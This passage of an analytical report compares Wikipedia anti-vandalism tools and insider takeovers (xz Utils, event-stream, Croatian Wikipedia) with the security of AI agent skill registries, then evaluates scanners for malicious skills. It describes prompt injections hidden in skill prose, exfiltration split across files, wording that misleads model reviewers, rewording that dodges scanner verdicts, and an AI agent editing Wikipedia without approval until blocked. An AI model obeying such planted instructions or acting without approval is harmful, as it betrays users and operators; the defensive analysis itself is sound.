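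These estimates are rough because they come from only 25 cases, and the 10% rests on about three edits. Readers of the study also objected to the sampling. The study gave a rarely vandalized page as much weight as a constantly vandalized one, where people probably fix damage faster. It also looked only at the latest vandalism on each page, so it could count an obvious prank from yesterday and miss a subtle lie from last year.

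An experiment with deliberate falsehoods found slower corrections. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (2008), a researcher added small "fibs" to biographies of philosophers, and editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. The reported median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes must leave out most or all of the uncorrected fibs, because at least half of all the fibs were still there after two days.

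Vandals also prefer popular pages. The Signpost (2009) reported editor Robert Rohde's estimate that about 0.4% of articles were vandalized at any given time in the first half of 2009, but 1.3% of page views went to vandalized articles.

### How ClueBot NG decides

The program ClueBot NG automatically reverts vandalism on English Wikipedia. Its developers trained it on edits that people had labeled as vandalism or constructive. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* page explains how it works.

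For each word an edit adds, the bot looks up how many good and bad edits in its training data added the same word. It combines these counts into a probability that the edit is vandalism, and does the same for two-word phrases. A neural network takes these probabilities and many other statistics about the edit, and produces a score between 0 and 1. The bot selects an edit for reverting if the score is above a threshold.

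The developers choose a false-alarm rate and calculate the threshold from it, using human-reviewed edits that were not used in training. With false alarms capped at 0.1% of constructive edits, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism. An older setting allowed 0.25% and caught about 55%. The bot's page still listed the 0.1% and 40% figures in 2024.

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism, which is close to the 5% damage rate that the 2007 analysis found. At the 0.1% setting, the bot would select about 2,000 bad edits and 95 good ones. At 0.25%, it would select 750 more bad edits and about 140 more good ones. People would still have to find thousands of bad edits at either setting.

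After scoring an edit, the bot applies further rules that prevent some false alarms. It does not revert users on a whitelist or most users who have many edits and few warnings, and it normally reverts the same user on the same page only once a day. These rules also protect anyone who hijacks a regular editor's account.

Scores used for human review need a different threshold from scores used for automatic reverting. Halfaker, who builds vandalism-detection tools, argues in *Notes on writing a Wikipedia Vandalism detection paper* (2016) that automatic reverting needs very few false alarms, while a list for human review should include at least 95% of the vandalism. Patrollers can tolerate false alarms because they check each edit before undoing it.

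ClueBot NG may be catching less of Wikipedia's vandalism than it once did. In *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?*, Samwalton9-WMF (2023) noted that an earlier paper reported about 2,500 to 5,000 edits a day, but that recent data showed a much lower rate.

### When the bot stopped

ClueBot NG went offline four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as a natural experiment in *When the Levee Breaks*. Without the bot, the overall time to revert an edit almost doubled. People and other tools initially reverted a smaller share of edits, but they eventually reverted the ones they had missed.

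The layers therefore overlapped enough that losing one mainly slowed the removal of vandalism, because volunteers could recognize the same obvious cases that the bot caught. The outages don't show that the layers also overlap on subtle damage, which the bot often misses even when it is running.

### Hoaxes that looked like articles

A hoax article describes a person, place or event that does not exist. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied 21,218 articles that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted. Volunteers check new articles, which is called patrolling, and they flagged 90% of these hoaxes during patrol or within an hour of it. The share flagged rose to only 92% after a day and 96% after a month, and about 1% of the hoaxes lasted for more than a year.

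A hoax that survived its first day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. Hoaxes that lasted a week or more had a median of three views a day, but 24 hoaxes received more than 10,000 views each. One, about an invented war called the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years.

The researchers then asked people to pick the hoax from a pair of articles, one hoax and one real, without searching the web. The 64 hoaxes had all survived patrol and were matched with real articles of similar length and formatting. People chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect short articles with few links, but the hoaxes in the test were generally longer than the real articles.

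A classifier, a program trained to sort articles into the two groups, was right 86% of the time. Unlike the people, it could use the creator's editing history and how often other articles had mentioned the subject before the article existed. When Kumar and colleagues limited it to the article's appearance, its accuracy fell to 47%. They had matched the articles on appearance, so a drop was expected, but it shows that the classifier's advantage came from information outside the text.

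The study could count only hoaxes that editors eventually discovered. When the researchers ran the classifier on Wikipedia's history, it found others, including the biography of a supposed popcorn entrepreneur that had lasted almost seven years.

### Wikidata and the weight of reputation

Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, stores facts as short statements, such as a person's date of birth. Reviewers can't spot a false date by its wording. *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli, 2017) describes a classifier that caught 89% of vandalism while reducing the number of edits people had to review by 98%. At the 2016 rate of about 80,000 human edits a day, people would still have to review about 1,600.

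The classifier relied heavily on who had made the edit and only lightly on what it changed, and its training labels encouraged this. The researchers counted an edit as vandalism only if someone had reverted it and its author had no advanced rights on the site, so they labeled every edit by a trusted user as harmless. They had some basis for this, since a manual check of 100 reverted edits by trusted users found no vandalism and seven edits that did damage in good faith. But this labeling gave the classifier no examples of sabotage from a trusted account, and the 89% does not measure how well it would catch an insider or someone who had hijacked an account.

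### Tools and threats in 2025 and 2026

Wikimedia now offers an automatic reverting tool, Automoderator, which each language community can adopt and adjust. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* lists nine Wikipedias with volunteer-maintained bots. When staff began the comparison in early 2026, they found that the Bulgarian bot had not run since August 2025 and the Portuguese one had apparently been inactive since 2020. Automoderator had already replaced the Spanish bot.

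Staff tested a proposed threshold for Automoderator on 4,508 edits to Simple English Wikipedia from one week in January 2026. Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of them, more than the 509 that people and bots together actually reverted. The threshold came from data on Indonesian Wikipedia, and a staff member concluded that it was probably wrong for Simple English Wikipedia.

Editors had undone 6.2% of the existing bot's reverts in that test. The other published percentages imply that the bot made only about 32 reverts, so 6.2% is about two mistakes. The 6.2% is also a share of reverts, while ClueBot NG's 0.1% is a share of good edits.

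AI-written text has made subtle errors easier to produce, often without intent to vandalize. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches people to edit Wikipedia, uses a detector called Pangram to look for such text. The nonprofit's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that in 2025, more than two-thirds of the flagged articles had plausible sentences citing real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. A patroller has to read the cited source to detect this.

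Pangram, the AI-text detector, wrongly flagged some practice pages, such as bibliographies. Wiki Education said in a 2026 follow-up, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, that it had no good way to measure how much AI-written text the detector misses.

English Wikipedia's editors adopted a guideline on November 24, 2025, against using language models to write new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). In March 2026 they extended the guideline to generating or rewriting article text, with exceptions for translation and for copyediting one's own writing.

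That month an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began writing articles on AI safety and other subjects. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that volunteers accepted some of its changes before one flagged an article around March 6. An administrator then blocked the agent, whose operator had not obtained approval to run a bot. The account had disclosed its use of AI, so an agent that hid this could well have lasted longer.

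Some threats don't involve editing articles. The Signpost (2026) reported that security testing had released a computer worm, a program that copies itself, on Meta-wiki, the site where volunteers coordinate Wikimedia's projects. English Wikipedia also deprecated archive.today, which stores copies of web pages that articles cite, after an attack on a blog and the discovery of altered content. Wikipedia's page history doesn't record changes to copies stored on outside sites.

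### What carries over to prompts and rules

Wikipedia's full edit history and easy reverts carry over well. A code repository records every change to a rules file, and a maintainer can restore an earlier version with one command. ClawHub's numbered versions also let a reviewer compare an update with earlier ones. But the history covers only the file itself, not outside material such as money-radar's product list, and a revert does not change existing copies.

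Most prompts and rules files lack Wikipedia's crowd of watching readers, so a project could assign named people to watch each instruction file and notify them of every change. This would help against a lone vandal and might expose an insider, as long as the insider isn't the only watcher.

Harmful edits to a skill are also often harder to spot than Wikipedia vandalism, much of which is nonsense or obscenity. A harmful line in a skill can look like a routine "backup" step, so the false philosopher biographies and the hoaxes are better guides than the four-minute median to how long it might last.

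Reputation is a weaker signal in a skill registry than on Wikipedia. Many honest publishers upload only one skill and have no earlier record, so a filter that penalizes newcomers would flag much of the registry. The filter would work better against vandals and fake accounts in an established code project, where most changes come from known people, but it would still favor malicious insiders and people using hijacked accounts.

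A small project can also tolerate far more false alarms than ClueBot NG can. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, people made about 700,000 edits to English Wikipedia in the last week of January 2026, not counting new articles, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% could affect hundreds of good edits a week. If a project receives only ten changes to its rules file in a month, a maintainer can read them all.

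## What happens when the attacker is a trusted member?

An attacker whom a project already trusts can skip most of the checks that stop strangers. Account-age limits, reputation scores and close review of first contributions all rely on past good behavior to predict future good behavior. It usually does, but an attacker can earn a good record through good work, or steal an account that has one, and then choose when to misuse it.

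A trusted member may also be able to publish releases, appoint other officers or decide what happens to a complaint. Such a member can therefore do more damage with one edit and weaken the checks that would have caught it.

### The xz Utils back door

xz Utils is a set of free compression tools that Lasse Collin maintained as what he called an "unpaid hobby project". Administrators log in to servers remotely through a program called OpenSSH, and on Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, three widely used versions of Linux, OpenSSH also loaded a library from xz. Anyone who controlled the compression library could therefore tamper with logins.

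According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a harmless patch, or proposed change, on October 29, 2021. The patches sent over the next months look fine even in hindsight.

In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Tan's patches were waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether Collin still maintained another version of the software. Collin apologized and said his resources were too limited. Kumar wrote on June 7 that nothing would progress without a new maintainer, and Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Two weeks later Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project.

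The timeline lists seven emails from these two names in two months. Many of the addresses involved have turned up nowhere else online, even in leaked data, and LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that people widely believe the accounts were fakes. Two accounts were enough because they didn't have to win a vote, only persuade one tired person that he was letting the users down.

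Collin replied on June 29 that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of December Tan was adding changes directly. A co-maintainer did not need anyone's approval to do so (The Intercept, 2024). Tan published a first release on March 18, 2023. Two days later Tan changed the settings of a Google service that searches open-source programs for bugs so that its reports about xz went to Tan. In July Tan made the service test xz without a feature that the back door would later use, though each of these steps could have been ordinary maintenance.

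Tan began the attack on February 23, 2024, by hiding harmful code inside test files. The project had long kept odd compressed files for testing, many made by hand, so reviewers did not expect to find readable source code for them. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0 as a downloadable archive with an altered script that was missing from the public repository, so even a reviewer who read every change there would not have seen it. When a Linux distributor built its package from the archive, the script moved the hidden code into the library. The attacker could then run any command on an affected server without logging in.

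Debian added the new version to its unstable edition within two days. The hidden code caused errors in a memory-checking tool, so Tan released a repaired version, 5.6.1, on March 9. An account named Hans Jansen, with almost no other trace online, then asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and Debian did on March 27.

The next day Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door. bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor* describes the discovery as an accident that began when he looked into a half-second delay. Debian went back to an older version the same day. Tan had been contributing for 29 months, and the harmful releases had been public for 33 days.

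Freund did not tell the xz project because someone inside it seemed to be responsible. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* quotes his reason as "the apparent upstream involvement". He wrote instead to Debian and then to a mailing list that Linux distributors use for security problems. This was wise, because mail to the project's bug-report address went to both Collin and Tan. Checking the releases' digital signatures would not have helped either, because the signatures were genuine. In a statement that Openwall (2024) preserved, Collin confirmed that Tan had created and signed both archives.

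### A stranger who asked

The attacker who took over event-stream in 2018 needed much less patience. event-stream was a small but popular package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had not used it for years. *Popular NPM Package Compromised* (2018) quotes his account of the handover: "he wanted to maintain the module, so I gave it to him". The newcomer, right9ctrl, had made a series of useful contributions before the transfer, according to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*.

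npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) dates the next step to September 9, when the new maintainer released a version that relied on another package, flatmap-stream. CNCF gives September 4. The harmful code was in flatmap-stream, so someone who read event-stream's own code would have seen only a new dependency.

The code did nothing on most machines. But when the developers of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, built their app, the code became part of the app, where it was meant to steal the keys of any account holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay first said that no affected version had reached the public, then confirmed that several had.

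npm heard of the problem on November 26, eleven weeks after the release, and removed the package. Grander and Tal, in *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor*, put the downloads by then at 8 million. So narrow a target gave almost all those users nothing to notice. As in xz, the attacker had disguised part of the code as test data.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

Tan and right9ctrl needed to get a change past people who would have objected to it. The administrators who took over Croatian Wikipedia, and controlled it from at least 2011 until 2020, worked in the open because they had silenced or driven away most of the people who could object.

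The Wikimedia Foundation published an anonymous outside expert's assessment of the case in 2021. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the assessment's description of the group as "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". One article on the site claimed that Hitler attacked Poland because Poles had committed genocide against Germans. Another described Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist wartime regime, as a "collection and labor camp".

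*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reconstructs the takeover from interviews. The founding editors became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation replaced them. For a while, one of its leaders was almost the only active "bureaucrat", a user who can appoint and remove administrators. Another leader set up private chat channels and placed friends in the administrator posts.

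That leader also installed two "checkusers", who can see the technical data used to detect when one person is running several accounts. According to an interviewee who had handled misconduct cases across Wikipedia, one of the two later fabricated such data. The group therefore controlled the main tool for exposing fake accounts while running a network of them. These accounts made the group's policies look popular and, The Record reports, helped its leader sway discussions and elections.

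Administrators blocked critics using whatever rule they could. One interviewee recalled an editor who was blocked for hate speech after pointing out the site's far-right bias. Another said administrators watched for edits on LGBT subjects and deleted them over points of language or style. As people left, fewer remained to resist the administrators.

Croatian newspapers reported on the problem in 2013, and the education minister advised pupils not to use the site. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) dates editors' complaints to about 2007. Critics also took the matter to Meta-wiki, but for years the discussions there did not remove the group. In November 2020, one of those discussions ended in a global ban for the leader, known as Kubura. Volunteers did most of the work of removing the group's other members.

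The assessment recommended that Croatian Wikipedia rebuild its local governance, choose administrators jointly with its sister editions, and consider merging with them. It warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. The Foundation admitted that it had not adequately understood some of the risks.

### Why Serbian Wikipedia fared better

Serbian Wikipedia began in the same month as the Croatian edition, uses the same software and serves readers who can mostly understand both languages. It also had nationalist editors, but no single group took over its governance. Kharazian and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference: how valuable a project is as a target, how open the path to office is, and what formal institutions it has.

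| | Croatian | Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| Devices reading it each month | 4 million | 4 million |
| Active editors each month | 181 | 318 |
| Path to office | Personal ties to the ruling group | In the early years, a month of editing |
| Removing an administrator | No written procedure as of June 2021 | A written procedure, with limits on who may vote |
| Outside organization | Little outreach and no partnerships, according to an interviewee | A registered nonprofit, Wikimedia Serbia |

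Nobody seized the smaller Bosnian Wikipedia or the joint Serbo-Croatian one, which few readers look for, because they were less valuable targets. Value cannot explain why the Croatian and Serbian editions fared differently, since both had a large national audience.

A founder of Serbian Wikipedia recalled making anyone who stayed for a month an administrator and anyone who stayed for two a bureaucrat. This early policy filled the posts with people who disagreed, though it sounds reckless after xz. One interviewee said the split between liberals and right-wingers was about even. No faction could act for long without another administrator stepping in.

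Serbian Wikipedia had written rules for what administrators could do and how to remove them. Voters in its elections needed an account at least three months old and a certain number of recent edits, which made it harder to rig a vote with newly created fake accounts. Kharazian and colleagues judge that the risk of capture is highest where the path to office is closed and the rules are informal, and lowest where the path is open and the rules are formal.

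They interviewed 15 people in 2022, including five who worked mainly on the Croatian edition and four who worked mainly on the Serbian one. Interviews like these are good evidence of how a takeover worked from day to day, including who appointed whom and where the group made decisions. Readers can also check some of the claims, such as the lack of a removal procedure, against public pages.

Fifteen interviews cannot show that the three conditions decided the outcome. The two communities differed in many ways, including the number of editors, so any of several causes could explain it. The capture may also be part of the reason the procedure was missing, since a group in power has little reason to write rules for its own removal.

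The interview sample is also skewed. All the interviews were in English, most interviewees saw capture as a threat, and two former Croatian administrators with key roles did not reply. The description of Serbian Wikipedia's early openness comes largely from one of its founders. The researchers found the same themes in machine-translated discussion pages, and they leave testing the explanation elsewhere to later work.

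Recent events make Serbian Wikipedia a less reassuring model. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six editors of Serbian Wikipedia from all Wikimedia sites on March 30, 2026. An early version of the article lists three of them as administrators, two of whom were also bureaucrats. Three more administrators then gave up their posts. The Foundation published no reasons, and an experienced editor said the six did not appear to be working together, so the bans are not proof of a second capture. They do show that the site had come to depend on very few people, since it has over 700,000 articles and now about ten active administrators.

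### A prompt library with one or two maintainers

A popular prompt library or rule set can be as valuable a target as a Wikipedia edition but have almost no governance. Often one person has full control, and there are no elections or rules for replacing them. An attacker can take over with one successful request, without needing ten years or a group of allies.

The Serbian lesson about openness does not transfer directly to a one-person library. Each new Serbian administrator joined others who could undo a bad decision. A newcomer to a one-person library gets half the power, or all of it if the owner leaves, as Tarr did. A small project can still open up safely if it separates the powers, for example by letting a newcomer review and edit for a long time before giving them the right to publish.

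Sabotage is also easier in a prompt than in xz. Tan had to hide compiled code, and its side effects (memory errors and a delay) gave people a reason to look. A harmful sentence in a skill causes no crash, so someone has to read it or notice that an agent has done something odd. But a rules file is usually short and in plain language, so a second person can read all of it in a few minutes, which nobody could have done with xz's test files.

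Every volunteer project eventually needs a new maintainer, and the safest handover lets users choose whether to follow the new one. The old maintainer can freeze the project and link to the successor's copy under a new name. Users who miss the notice keep an old version without fixes, which is a real but small drawback for a file of writing advice. If the successor has to take over the original name, the registry can announce the change and review the next release as if it came from a stranger. When Tarr handed over event-stream, the new maintainer also took over its existing users, who had little reason to check the package again.

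### Which remedies would have helped?

Sharing release rights helps only if two people have to approve each release. xz had two maintainers during the attack, but Tan could publish alone, so having a second maintainer made the project easier to attack without providing a check on releases. If releases had needed both signatures, Tan would have had to get the altered archive past Collin, which might still have worked. The project's records list Collin as the person who added another of Tan's changes, in which a small typo disabled a security feature, although Tan may have forged the entry.

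Building each release from the public repository would have excluded the extra script, and Arch Linux switched to this method for xz on the day of the discovery. Maintainers of a prompt library can do the same by publishing exactly the text reviewers approved. A lone maintainer could trade reviews with the owner of a similar library.

Fixed terms of office suit large communities better than small ones. One interviewee described a Wikipedia edition where any member can start a process that makes an administrator stand for reelection. On the Croatian Wikipedia, the group's fake accounts would have voted too, so fixed terms need voting rules like the Serbian ones. Fixed terms would not have stopped Tan, who did much of the work and would probably have won reelection. Idle accounts are useful mainly to people who steal them, so small projects would gain more from canceling publishing rights that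 nobody has used for a year.

Public logs did not prevent either of the two long-running cases. Everyone could see Croatian Wikipedia's edits, but the group made its decisions in private chats. The logs did make the later investigations possible, and the detailed xz timeline exists because the project's emails and code changes were public. A project should keep public logs for that reason, and make appointments and changes to publishing rights as visible as edits to the text.

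Appeals to outsiders had the most uneven results. Debian acted within a day of Freund's warning, while Croatian editors waited about 13 years from the early complaints to Kubura's ban. Debian could check a technical claim itself and withdraw the package on its own authority. People on Meta-wiki had to judge a dispute about Croatian history in which the accused also controlled the local evidence about fake accounts.

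The Foundation could intervene but seldom did. Hong Kong Free Press (2021) counted 93 users the Foundation had banned since 2012, including seven from mainland China that year. The Foundation gave no explanation when it acted against the Serbian editors, and community members drafted an open letter in response. Secrecy may protect people who complain, but it prevents anyone from checking whether the decision was fair.

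For a prompt library, the natural place to appeal is the registry or site that hosts the files. It should accept reports that bypass the maintainer, suspend a suspicious release while a person examines it, and give its reasons afterward. Automatic suspension would be risky because a few fake accounts could trigger it against an honest project, as they could with ClawHub's report button.

If an appeal fails, contributors can usually copy the project and leave. Croatian editors could move to the Serbo-Croatian edition, which one interviewee described as a home for "refugees" from the national ones. Most readers stayed with the Croatian edition, partly because search engines sent them to their own country's edition. A captured skill would likewise keep its name, download count and place in search results, and agents that choose skills by these would keep installing it. A registry could make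 leaving more effective by showing on the original skill's page that its former contributors now maintain a copy.

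## How well do automated scanners catch harmful contributions?

Several scanners catch over 90% of malicious skills in tests. On a real registry, though, most of their alarms would usually be false, because malicious skills are rare and many harmless ones also run commands, read passwords and contact outside servers. Most scanners are worst at detecting harmful instructions written in ordinary prose.

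### Four kinds of scanner

A pattern scanner searches a skill's files for fixed warning signs, such as code that reads a password file. It is fast, and anyone can check why it flagged a skill. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured the limits of this approach with 266 malicious skills they made, mostly by inserting attacks into real ones. Their scanner combines five checks into a score from 0 to 100, giving the most weight to a check for code that reads a secret, encodes it and sends it out.

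The scanner flagged 26 of 28 skills that stole data but only 5 of 12 prompt injections, and those five contained code as well as prose. It flagged none of the 11 skills that destroyed files, because they used the same commands as ordinary cleanup scripts.

A signature scanner compares files with records of known malware. VirusTotal, which ClawHub uses, does this with many antivirus programs at once. It can recognize known malware inside a new skill, but not a newly written harmful sentence, because no record matches it.

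A language model can read a skill's instructions and code together and judge whether each step fits the skill's stated purpose, so it is better at checking prose than scanners that match patterns or signatures. But a strict model reviewer also flags harmless steps that resemble attacks, such as routine backups. *MalSkills* adds that a skill's wording can mislead the model reviewing it.

The fourth kind runs the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment often stocked with fake passwords, and records the files it opens and the connections it makes. This shows what the skill did, even if its description was false. A sandbox can miss harm that starts after the test run, and it records little when the harm lies in what the agent tells the user. *MalSkillBench* found no system records of such attacks to check, so it used a language model to judge the agent's replies.

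Scanners perform better when they combine methods. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, using the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a scanner catches every malicious skill and flags no harmless ones. A language model that read only the skill scored 0.70. Adding sandbox records raised the score to 0.85, and adding pattern matches as well raised it to 0.89. The full combination caught 68 of the malicious skills and flagged five harmless ones.

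No scanner can check text that a skill will download later, such as money-radar's product list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a more extreme case in which a skill for Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, re-downloads its own instructions every few hours.

### Why published rates range from under 1% to almost half

Published rates of "bad" skills count three different things. A security weakness is something an attacker could exploit, such as a request that users paste in an access key. A suspicious pattern is something malicious skills often contain, such as a download from an unknown site. Confirmed malice means people have examined the skill and concluded that its author intended harm.

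The February 2026 audit by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work for the security company Snyk, examined 3,984 skills. It confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious and found a critical issue in 534 (13.4%) and a less severe issue in 1,467 (36.8%). The headline of a Snyk blog post described the last group as "1467 Malicious Payloads", and *MalSkills* repeats that description.

Every confirmed malicious skill in the audit had set off the detectors for malicious code and suspicious downloads. This is weak evidence about how many attacks the detectors miss, because the team looked for malicious skills among those the scanners had flagged.

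The marketplaces' own scanners have the highest flag rates. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026; first titled *Malicious or Not*) found that these scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. Scanners also seldom flagged the same skills. The paper compared five scanners, three used by the marketplace and two run by the researchers, on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of these skills, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five.

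The team then checked whether flagged skills fit the GitHub projects that contained them. A skill that runs commands on servers, for example, makes sense in a project for managing servers. For 2,887 cases that two scanners had both rated as risky, the team had a language model compare the skill with its project's description and code. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

That 0.52% is a share of flagged cases, not of all skills. The sample also left out ClawHub, where researchers have found most of the known attacks, because its skills have no linked GitHub project. The final count depended on whether the whole project looked malicious, so the method could clear a harmful skill that an insider or hijacker had added to a legitimate project. As a check, two people reviewed 18 flagged projects and judged all of them harmless, but 18 is too few to rule out rare attacks.

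| Share of skills | Where | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 46.8% | ClawHub | Alarms from the marketplace's own scanners |
| 13.4% | Snyk audit | At least one critical issue |
| 1.9% | Snyk audit | Malicious skills confirmed by hand |
| 0.16% | skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Malicious behavior confirmed by a sandbox run and two reviewers |

### Why most alarms are false

*Do Not Mention This to the User* reports the lowest figure, 157 malicious skills among 98,380. A scanner that catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would catch 149 of the 157, but it would also flag about 4,911 of the other 98,223. Only about 3% of its roughly 5,060 alarms would be correct.

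The general formula is:

share of alarms that are correct = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of skills that are malicious, c is the share of malicious skills the scanner catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is very small, false alarms far outnumber correct ones. In practice the result can be even lower than 3%. At most 1.1% of the alarms from the best pattern-only scanner in the same study were correct.

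A much larger share of the same scanner's alarms would be correct during an attack. On February 1, when Koi counted 341 malicious skills among ClawHub's 2,857, about 72% would have been correct. *MalSkills* reports a similar difference between registries. Its researchers confirmed 230 of 252 alarms on ClawHub, but only 25 of 97 on Skills Directory, where malicious skills were much rarer.

An operator can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but the scanner then misses more attacks. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to score each skill, so that an operator can choose the threshold. They compared it with other reviewers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table below applies some of their test results, and VirusTotal's from *MalSkillBench*, to the same 98,380 skills.

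| Scanner (share caught, false-alarm rate) | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen, low threshold (99%, 22.6%) | 155 | 2 | 22,198 | 0.7% |
| SkillScreen, standard threshold (95.6%, 3.3%) | 150 | 7 | 3,241 | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (72.1%, 0.7%) | 113 | 44 | 688 | 14% |
| VirusTotal (21.6%, 0.1%) | 34 | 123 | 98 | 26% |

These figures are illustrative, since the scanners would perform differently on a real registry. Replacing the low-threshold SkillScreen with GPT-5.5 would save people from checking about 21,500 harmless skills but let 42 more malicious ones through.

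A scanner that catches 95% of attacks would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.15% for half its alarms to be correct. ClueBot NG, with its false-alarm rate capped at 0.1%, caught only about 40% of Wikipedia's vandalism.

### What the tests found

*MalSkillBench* is the broadest test of existing scanners. It includes 3,214 malicious skills that a language model made by inserting known kinds of attack into real skills, all of which passed a check in a sandbox. Another 703 malicious skills came from real attacks, and 27 came from scanners' own test files. The comparison set is 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub that had passed the site's screening.

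The best performer, Sentry's scanner with language-model review, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 harmless ones, or 23%. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 86.6% and flagged 620 harmless ones. Most scanners were worse at catching attacks written in prose than attacks written in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in prose, and Cisco's pattern scanner caught 46.9% and 18.7%.

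Sentry's scanner still caught 97.6% of the prose attacks. The researchers' detailed results do not support the claim in their abstract that the strongest scanner "collapses" on such attacks. A scanner can catch most harmful prose if its operator accepts many false alarms.

VirusTotal's result depended heavily on the choice of attacks. It caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 from real attacks. Most of those installed malware, and two accounts had published 81% of them. A test limited to past attacks would therefore have made VirusTotal look like one of the best scanners. Its false-alarm count, 4 in 4,000, probably also makes it look better than it is, because ClawHub's screening already included VirusTotal.

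*MalSkillBench* also tested tools made to detect prompt injection in other settings. One of them, DataSentinel, flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills. Such tools look for instructions where there should be none, so they don't suit skills or rules files, which are meant to contain instructions. Few of these tests cover rules files or plain prompts, so the results for prose attacks are the best available guide to how scanners would handle those files and prompts.

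The scanner in *MalSkills* connects evidence from different files. One file might tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic report, a second might add the user's cloud password to it, and a third might upload it. Each step can look routine on its own. In a test on 100 malicious skills and 100 popular harmless ones, the scanner caught 92 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of the harmless ones. Without the language model that made the final judgment, it wrongly flagged 49.

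The team then scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries. The scanner flagged 620, and people confirmed 400 of them as malicious. The false-alarm rate was about 0.15%, compared with 5% in the test, perhaps because the popular skills in the test did more risky-looking things than the average skill does. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the scanner missed in the registries.

Results for a single product can also vary widely. Four teams tested Cisco's scanner with its language-model option. One of them developed *SkillSentry* (2026), a rival tool that runs skills in decoy environments.

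| Test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *MalSkills* | 96% | 23% |
| *MalSkillBench* | 93% | 37% |
| *SkillSentry* | 97% | 54% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 85% | 67% |

The tests used different skills, and at least three of them paired the scanner with different language models. In the third test, *SkillSentry* itself caught 96% of harmful skills and flagged under 5% of harmless ones. That is a much better balance, but SkillSentry's own developers ran the comparison.

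Scanners that learn from examples are especially prone to flagging unfamiliar harmless skills as malicious. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,740 skills from 11 sources, then tested scanners on sources left out of training. The best of its trained scanners caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. SkillScreen's false-alarm rate rose from 3.3% to 36.0% in the same kind of test.

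One source contained 90 pairs of skills that differed only in their commands. The harmless version might report free disk space, while the malicious one deleted files. SkillScreen flagged all 180 skills, so it was reacting to the text each pair shared and not to the commands. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the 90 harmless versions.

Real attacks can also be harder to catch than constructed ones. Ou and colleagues built a scanner around small language models that a company can run on its own computers. Its F1 score was 0.905 on *MalSkillBench* but 0.807 on a test using confirmed malicious skills from real registries.

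### What happens to a suspicious skill

A scanner can flag a harmful skill without stopping it. Saha and colleagues took 47 skills that had passed every check and made two versions of each, adding a plainly harmful instruction to both. They ran the 94 results through their own copy of a ClawHub-style scanning system, which flagged all of them but rated only about 68% "malicious" and the rest "suspicious".

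About 32% of these harmful skills would have stayed available under ClawHub's February 2026 policy of only warning about suspicious skills, even though the scanners had flagged every one. When the researchers rewrote the harmful instructions, the skills often avoided a verdict that would have blocked them.

A warning leaves the decision to a user who knows less than the registry does, or to an agent that may install the skill anyway. If nearly half the skills on a site carry warnings, people will probably learn to ignore the warnings. But blocking every suspicious skill would remove thousands of legitimate ones.

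A registry can instead treat "suspicious" as a reason for another check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend holding skills with critical findings until a person has looked at them. In their audit, that would have meant reviewing 534 skills, of which at least 76, or one in seven, were malicious. *MalSkillBench* reports over 500 new submissions a day on major platforms. If 13.4% of those had critical findings, people would need to review about 67 skills a day, which would take 11 hours at ten minutes each.

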